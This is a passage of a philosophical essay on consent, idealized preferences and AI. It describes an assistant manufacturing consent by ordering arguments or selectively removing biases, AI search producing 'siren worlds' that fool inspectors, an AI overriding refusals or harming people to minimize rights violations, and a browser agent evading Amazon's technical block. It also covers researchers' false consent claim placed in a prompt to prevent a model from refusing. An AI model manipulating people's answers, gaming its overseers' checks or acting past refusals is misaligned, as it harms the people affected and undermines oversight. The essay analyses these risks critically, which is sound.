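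Sobel also worried that an ideal self with a far richer life might conclude that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. The same commenter attributed this to people feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An ideal self that judged outcomes without comparing them to its own condition wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. A reader might also accept that some pairs of lives have no correct ranking. That would be a modest concession in a theory of well-being, but it would leave an AI without an answer when it has to choose between two such lives.

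### Why idealize at all

Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what entitles subjectivists to replace a person's actual wishes with idealized ones. Replacing a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. Improving a person's judgement would make sense for the same reason if what is good for her didn't depend on what she wants. Subjectivists think it does, so they can't give this reason. Enoch thinks that they idealize because actual desires give implausible answers, and that this is ad hoc.

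Sobel replies that the ideal self needs better information about the options, and that facts about what an option would be like don't depend on anyone's desires. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, experts might have her cleanse her palate and taste the flavours in different orders, which they can do without knowing the answer in advance. Someone who wants to marry a man only because she is wrong about him doesn't really want him as he is. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

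Sobel's reply works quite well when Fred wants the diamond all along and is wrong only about where it is. It is less convincing when the change makes people more like who they wish they were, because reducing Fred's hatred of Steve does more than correct his beliefs about his options.

Enoch's challenge also seems harder to answer for consent. A good reason to care about Ana's answer is that it is hers, and each further improvement makes the ideal answer less clearly hers. If the improvements matter because they make the answer more accurate, the ideal Ana is useful as evidence, just as a good watch is useful as evidence of the time.

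### Two orders of argument

A capable AI adds a difficulty that these philosophers mostly didn't face, because it can forecast where each way of idealizing a person would lead. Suppose Ana has no settled view about what insurance is for, and her assistant wants to know whether she would share her health records after reflection. There are two good arguments for her to consider:

- Fair pricing: people should pay for their own level of risk, so healthy people may accept a discount for sharing their records.
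- Shared risk: insurance exists to spread risk, so healthy people shouldn't use their records to leave sicker people with higher premiums.

Ana reasons carefully. She accepts an argument if it fits the principles she already holds and rejects it if it conflicts with them.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pricing, then shared risk | She accepts that people should pay for their own risk | She rejects shared risk as unfair to healthy people | Share |
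| Shared risk, then fair pricing | She accepts that insurance should spread risk | She rejects fair pricing as unfair to sick people | Refuse |

In both cases Ana has heard the same arguments, knows the same facts and holds consistent views. Repeating the arguments wouldn't change her mind, and she would endorse her own reasoning. The assistant can therefore choose her ideal answer by choosing the order in which it presents the arguments.

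Ana's answer also depends on when the assistant stops giving her information. If she learned that the opposite order would have convinced her of the opposite principle, she might lose confidence in both and decide not to share her records yet. An assistant trying to get her consent would start with fair pricing and stop before telling her this.

The assistant could also choose which biases to remove. Suppose the saving is worth 100 to her but feels like 140 because she gets it immediately, and the loss of privacy is worth −110 but feels like −150 because she has just read about a leak. With both biases she refuses, since 140 − 150 = −10. She also refuses if the assistant corrects both, since 100 − 110 = −10, or only her impatience, since 100 − 150 = −50. But if it corrects only her fear, she agrees, since 140 − 110 = 30, and the assistant could truthfully say that it had removed a bias.

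*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values by asking questions could bias the answers it gets. It might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired or alert, or use leading questions and thought experiments that favor one answer. An AI that extrapolates a person's wishes could do all of this to its model of her without her ever seeing the questions.

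Yudkowsky would let programmers try about three definitions of volition if earlier ones failed, but he thought trying sixteen was a sign of incompetence. Extra tries make a yes more likely, as they do with cookie banners. If each reasonable procedure had an independent 20% chance of producing a yes, the chance of getting at least one would rise from 49% with three procedures to 97% with sixteen. Real procedures would be less independent, so the increase would be smaller, but an assistant could still report only the one that produced a yes.

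One remedy is for the AI to simulate Ana hearing the arguments in many different orders, and to act only if the results agree. In Yudkowsky's terms, Ana's two endpoints are a case of spread, and the AI should leave her options open. That works well for her records, because she can send them later. But ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the AI could test only a sample for any sizeable debate, and someone still has to decide which arguments to include. Ana also can't reset between arguments if the first has changed how she judges the second.

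People could also commit to the procedure before anyone knows what answer it will give, much as Armstrong and colleagues would tie a reward to an answer the agent can't affect. That would take the choice away from the AI, but it wouldn't show that people had chosen the right order.

### Siren worlds

Even with a fixed procedure, the AI could choose what to show the ideal judge. Armstrong illustrates the danger with an evil AI that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes into existence. The AI would design a "siren world", which seems wonderful however the inspectors examine it but hides terrible suffering where they wouldn't think to look.

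Even an AI that isn't evil could find a siren world, because such worlds exist among the possible futures and an unlimited search for the world that most impresses the inspectors could reach one. The search might also find a "marketing world", which conceals nothing especially evil but is devoted entirely to making a good impression. Happy people don't spend all day proving their happiness to a possible observer, so a good world may score lower than one full of puppets that do.

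Suppose one possible world in a million is good enough, and one in a trillion is a siren world that scores higher than any good one. If the AI examines worlds at random and takes the first that passes, the chance of getting a siren world is about one in a million. If it examines ten trillion and takes the highest-scoring one, the chance is more than 99.99%, even though the inspectors are the same.

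Armstrong therefore prefers limited searches. For example, people might consider only the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million possible worlds. This set is more likely to include a good world than the same number of worlds chosen at random. It is unlikely to include a siren world unless one of the decisions involves an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

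An ideal judge would be harder to fool than an ordinary one, but a search for whatever most impresses it would still favour options whose flaws it can't see. The Last Judge has the same weakness if the AI keeps revising its plan until the judge says yes. Arbital gives a similar reason for not trying a dozen definitions of CEV until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

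### An adviser without a right to refuse

If an AI overcame all these problems and always knew what a fully informed Ana would recommend, it would be an excellent adviser, but it still wouldn't have her permission to send the records. Similarly, an accountant who is always right about a client's investments still needs her agreement to move her money.

Full-information theories aren't meant to give this authority either, since they are about what is good for people. As Sobel notes, they usually allow for informed self-sacrifice, in which someone knowingly chooses what is worse for her. So even if we knew exactly what was good for Ana, we still wouldn't know what she would choose, let alone what others may do to her.

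A defender could reply that the ideal Ana is still Ana, only wiser, so following the ideal Ana's wishes respects Ana more than acting on her mistake. This reply is most persuasive when the ideal person differs little from the actual one, as with Enoch's walker, who doesn't know that the bridge is unstable. But if he hears about the danger, understands it and still wants to cross, the claim that he "really" wants to turn back becomes much weaker. Demski's golem is a more extreme case, because it would need far more than one missing fact to change its mind.

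Yudkowsky takes much the same view of dealings between people. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", he thinks others should accept that, partly because people are too quick to interfere in each other's lives for their own good. But Yudkowsky doesn't think the same rule suits a powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that would obey his order to stop arguing and grant a deadly wish.

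The example gives an AI a good reason to decline some requests. It doesn't show that the AI may do things to Fred that he has refused, because declining to help him doesn't require his permission. An AI could decline because it predicts that he would regret the wish, without claiming to exercise his rights.

For Ana's records, the difference might work like this:

| Ana's actual answer | Her predicted ideal answer | What the assistant may do |
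|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Send the records |
| Yes | No | Tell her what she seems to have missed and ask again. If she still says yes, it may send them or decline to help. |
| No | Yes | Explain why she might reconsider, if she wants to hear it, but not send them |
| None yet | Yes | Ask her |

The ideal answer is useful in every row but never overrides her refusal. She could give it more authority through a standing delegation, for example by telling the assistant that whenever it can't reach her, it should act on what she would want after a week's thought.

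If the right to refuse belongs to the ideal Ana, whoever decides how to idealize her controls it in practice. They could waive it just by putting fair pricing first. The actual Ana can at least object to the procedure, ask for another argument or say no without giving a reason.

Yudkowsky says that a CEV would have no moral authority and nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. He describes it as emergency first aid for humanity. First aid is a better comparison than consent, but doctors who act on a prediction of what a patient would want in an emergency normally do so because the patient can't answer, and most of humanity can. He would reply that people's actual decisions may lead to disaster, and he expects their direct votes to replace the AI's extrapolations once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, their refusals would be only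 one input to the prediction, and the AI would be most likely to override them when they conflicted with it.

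## Whose permission is needed when others are affected

CEV replaces permission with a prediction partly because nobody could ask all of humanity. Everyday requests can raise a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose Ana's health records mention her mother's breast cancer. If Ana agrees to share the records, she gives up some of her mother's privacy as well as her own, and she may not have the authority to do that. An AI agent acting for one person often deals with things that other people also have authority over, and the user's permission doesn't mean the others have agreed.

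### Amazon v. Perplexity

The clearest legal example is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can buy things for a user who is signed in to her Amazon account. The user has agreed to this, but Amazon hasn't. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier against the assistant on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded the barrier within 24 hours. Amazon demanded in October that Perplexity stop, and sued in November.

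Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. It accused Perplexity of configuring Comet to hide that an AI agent was shopping, and argued that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is still unlawful, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity called Amazon's threat to sue bullying and said that its users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. It also argued that Amazon was less worried about security than about shoppers seeing fewer ads. Amazon disputed this and said it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

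In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order before it took effect.

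On 4 August the appeals court threw out the injunction, mainly because it considered the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On that reasoning, the user accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably hasn't broken the CFAA. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents.

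Amazon asked for another hearing, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The courts had by then ruled only on the injunction, leaving the main dispute open.

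### Authority over an account

Nobody in the case denied that users had agreed. The judges disagreed about whether that was enough, which depended on who they thought was entering Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at a hearing in June that a user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. On that analogy, the user can lend her key, but the building's owner may still have a say over who uses it. If the assistant is only a tool, the user is the one going in, and the only permission that matters is the one Amazon gave her when she opened her account.

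Consent seems better judged by what each party has authority over. The user can decide what to buy, how to spend her money and who sees her order history. Amazon can set the terms for using its servers, within the law. Neither can give permission for the other.

Losing money because of an act doesn't by itself give anyone this authority. A new bakery may take half the customers of the bakery across the street, but it doesn't need that bakery's permission to open. Likewise, Amazon may earn less from advertising if software does the shopping. That loss alone doesn't seem to give it a veto, though its claim to control its own servers is stronger.

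The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since used those terms against Meta's AI assistant, Muse, which it began blocking on 20 September. Constantin reports that Muse users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Most customers presumably agreed without reading them. That matters little if Amazon only wants to keep agents off its own servers, because it doesn't need customers' consent to do so. It matters much more if Amazon wants to hold a customer liable for breaking conditions she didn't know she had accepted.

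The law professor Eric Goldman raises this risk in comments on McCarthy's article. If Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon, Amazon may have claims against Perplexity's users. And if websites could freely create such barriers by contract, people would have to check whether they had permission to visit each site. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't back up Amazon's clear refusal, since operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and he expects no easy answer.

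Amazon's argument that agents should identify themselves seems stronger than its argument that platforms should be able to veto them. Amazon says that Muse, like Comet, doesn't identify itself while browsing. A platform can't refuse an agent that passes for a human shopper, so the agent gets access as if the platform had agreed. But a platform that can recognise agents can also block them just to protect its advertising income.

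### Consent that a model couldn't verify

Comet's assistant at least has good evidence that its user agreed, because she gave it the instruction. In an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, a language model had only the researchers' word that people had agreed. Over several months, they secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025.

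The people who posted had asked for arguments, but the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, so they hadn't invited those. A university ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

For some comments, a model first read a user's posting history and guessed personal details such as age, gender, ethnicity and politics to help tailor the argument. The researchers told this model in its prompt that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it needn't worry about ethics or privacy, but nobody had asked the users.

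The researchers presumably added this false sentence so that the model wouldn't refuse, and they reused it for each user in place of that person's permission. A model that sees only a prompt and a list of posts can't contact the person who wrote them, so a rule such as "profile people only with their consent" would have done little to protect it from the lie.

A claim of consent is good evidence only if people who lack consent rarely make it, and anyone can easily type one. Suppose 80% of people who ask a model to profile someone have that person's permission and say so, and three quarters of the rest falsely claim to have it. The claim then raises the probability of consent from 80% to only about 84%. For sensitive acts, a system could require evidence from the person affected, such as a signed record. This would inconvenience honest researchers, and a model working from text alone would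 have to refuse some legitimate requests.

Claude Code's classifier can ignore the agent's claims of permission because it can identify which messages came from the user. But in the Reddit experiment, the researchers were the users, and they claimed that other people had given permission.

*Can AI be Consentful?* describes how Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for a facial recognition tool that police forces later used. Clearview didn't ask or inform the people in the photographs, and it ignored the websites' terms. Asking every account holder still wouldn't have been enough, because people also post photographs of their friends, relatives and passers-by.

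### Asking everyone an act affects

Demski suggested that his household robot might need consent only from the people an act affects. To cook dinner, the robot would need the household's agreement. But an act that affects the whole future would seem to need everyone's consent, which he thought impossible to get. He left the question open.

Even a walk to buy bananas could slightly affect everyone through the weather, so a rule requiring permission from everyone affected would require worldwide consent for the walk unless it excluded such effects. The rule would also give an existing bakery a veto over a new one. Limiting it to people whose rights are at stake would avoid these problems, but someone would then have to decide who has which rights, and the judges in the Amazon case couldn't agree on who was entering the computer.

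Unanimity also becomes very unlikely in large groups. If each person independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that 100 people all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 people, it is about one in 23,000.

A system rewarded for getting agreement could choose whom to ask instead of changing anyone's mind. Suppose it is seeking permission to open a noisy delivery depot in a district of 1,000 households. Thirty of the 40 households within earshot object, along with 70 of the other 960. If the system asks the whole district, 90% agree, but if it asks only the households that will hear the lorries, 25% do. In another case, it might get more agreement by defining "affected" so narrowly that most objectors don't count. A system that can forecast each household's answer could compare thousands of boundaries and pick one that looks reasonable and gets agreement.

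### People who don't exist yet

Nobody can ask future people anything. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that this could make an AI with strict moral rules dangerous. Many rights-based theories hold that nobody may impose serious harm on someone without her consent. Some philosophers use this to argue for anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children:

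1. Creating a person causes her serious harms, since every life includes some.
2. She can't consent before she exists.
3. So there are strong moral reasons against creating her.
4. Not creating her violates nobody's rights, because people who never exist have none.

An AI that accepted this might refuse to help create anyone. But D'Alessandro imagines that the AI expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to fill the galaxy with new beings. If it wanted to minimise the violations it ever commits, it might prefer to disable or kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now rather than help create 10²³ others. If it wasn't allowed to commit violations along the way, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could persuade or coerce everyone else.

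D'Alessandro also discusses an argument that an AI should do almost nothing, based on premises that don't involve consent. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill start from two common views, that harms count for much more than equal benefits and that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Even a drive to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive, and therefore which children are born. The driver has partly caused everything those children suffer, so staying at home looks better. A rule requiring consent from everyone affected can also lead to a similar paralysis, because most acts affect future people, who can't consent.

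D'Alessandro endorses a reply to the paralysis argument. If an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The drive changes who will be born without making the future more dangerous for anybody. A consent rule could likewise require agreement only from people whose expected risk an act increases. Demski's robot could then buy bananas, but the rule wouldn't settle what the robot should do about an act that endangered future people.

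Being glad about something afterwards doesn't amount to having permitted it beforehand, as with Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, so the fact that most people are glad to have been born doesn't answer the anti-natalist. Hypothetical consent doesn't help much either. Doctors can try to predict what an unconscious patient would have said, but before conception there is nobody whose answer anyone could predict. A better reply may be that consent is only one way to justify exposing someone to harm. For example, parents vaccinate babies without their consent, for the babies' own good.

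The strongest reply for designers is that people alive today haven't consented to sterilisation or death, so a consent rule forbids those acts too. The exception is an AI that tries to minimise total violations and commits some now to prevent more later. D'Alessandro notes that several philosophers defend reading moral rules this way, but designers could instead treat consent as a limit on each act rather than a goal.

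Such a limit wouldn't rule out the persuasion campaign. D'Alessandro thinks that human extinction could still be a tragedy if a superhumanly persuasive AI got people to agree to it, and that the line between persuasion and manipulation may be too unclear to prevent this. He also considers contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Few people would accept a principle that required their extinction. But an AI certain of its own principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable, which is a good reason to count actual refusals, reasonable or not.

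He doubts that adding safety rules at the top would work, partly because they might conflict with the moral rules beneath them. That problem seems less serious than he suggests, since a clear ranking can settle a conflict by letting the higher rule override the lower one. His objection about risk is stronger. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a rule that forbids any such chance forbids nearly everything, and any higher threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

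### Substitutes for unanimity

Groups usually decide without everyone's agreement. The common methods differ in how they treat a refusal, and an AI that could forecast people's answers could exploit each method.

| Method | What happens to someone who refuses | How an AI seeking a yes could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision | The others outvote her | Split a plan into parts that each win a majority |
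| Representation | Her representative may or may not object | Concentrate on persuading the few people who vote |
| Veto | She stops the plan | Argue that she isn't one of the people with a veto |
| Compensation | She gets something for her loss | Predict the least she would accept and offer exactly that |

Splitting a plan can be surprisingly effective. In this example, three equally large groups vote on three proposals, and each number is what a proposal is worth to a member of that group:

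| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes |
| Second proposal | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes |
| Third proposal | −3 | +1 | +1 | Passes |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | Would fail unanimously |

Everyone votes in their own interest and understands each proposal, yet all three groups end up worse off. A human politician might find such a sequence of proposals by chance, while an AI with good forecasts could search for one. Voting on the whole package would prevent that outcome in this case, provided voters know the package exists.

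Representation makes informed consent more realistic, because a hundred people can study a proposal that a million wouldn't read. But it also means fewer people have to be persuaded. If each representative needs half the votes in her district and a plan needs half the representatives, the plan can pass with the support of only about a quarter of voters. People abroad and future people usually have no representative at all. A government could appoint someone to speak for future generations, but her authority would come from the government, and future generations couldn't dismiss her for representing them badly.

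Vetoes protect minorities best, but they favour leaving things as they are. That is a good default when an act is irreversible and waiting causes few problems, but a poor one when waiting also does harm.

Compensation can persuade some objectors. Suppose a plan is worth 10 each to 900 people and costs 100 others 30 each. The winners gain 9,000 in total, so they could pay every loser 30 and still keep 6,000. If each loser has a veto, the last one to agree could hold out for up to 6,030. An AI that could predict everyone's lowest price would stop people from bluffing about it, but each loser would then get exactly 30 and no share of the surplus that their agreement made possible. Money can't settle some objections. A patient who refuses blood on religious grounds may not want money for receiving it.

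None of these methods gets consent from a person who still refuses, so they need some other justification, such as a fair procedure or the need to reach some decision. That can be enough for a tax or a new road. It seems less adequate for operating on someone, where most people think the majority should have no vote at all.

### Simulated citizens

Simulating the public with language models could cost much less than consulting it. A planner might show a proposal to a million digital twins to find groups it would harm, confusing wording, or objections that the office had not considered. This could improve the proposal before real people see it, and a mistaken objection would do little damage because people could check it.

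Counting the twins' votes would be riskier. Suppose a simulated referendum misclassifies 30% of opponents as supporters, roughly the error rate of Wu and colleagues' predictor without personal histories, and 5% of supporters as opponents. If 45% of real people support the plan, the simulation will show about 59% support. Even accurate totals wouldn't be enough if everyone has a veto, because each person's answer then matters. If one person in 1,000 objects, the same simulation has a 30% chance of missing her and would wrongly count about 50 supporters as objectors.

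Even a perfect simulation couldn't authorise the plan, for the same reason that a forecast of Ana's answer isn't her permission. Voting also lets people hear from each other, organise, bargain and reject the question, which prediction doesn't. A government that replaced real votes with simulated ones would take these powers away from its citizens, who would have no obvious way to vote it out.

### Public buy-in for superintelligence

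The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, applies the question of whose permission is needed to an act that could affect everyone. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

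If superintelligence could do irreversible harm, the statement sets the right default, because developers would have to wait until people agreed. Requiring scientific consensus as well should make the public's answer better informed. But public buy-in is weaker than consent from everyone, and people who never agreed would face the same risks as those who did. Requiring unanimity would in practice ban development permanently, so a lower standard is reasonable for anyone who wants development to remain possible.

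The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a bare majority of Americans would be roughly one person in fifty worldwide. It also doesn't define "strong" or specify who would ask the question. Developers, and governments that wanted the technology, could use persuasive AI to campaign for a yes. Agreeing on the wording, who votes and the threshold well before the vote would reduce their influence over the result, but they could still influence what people believe when they vote.
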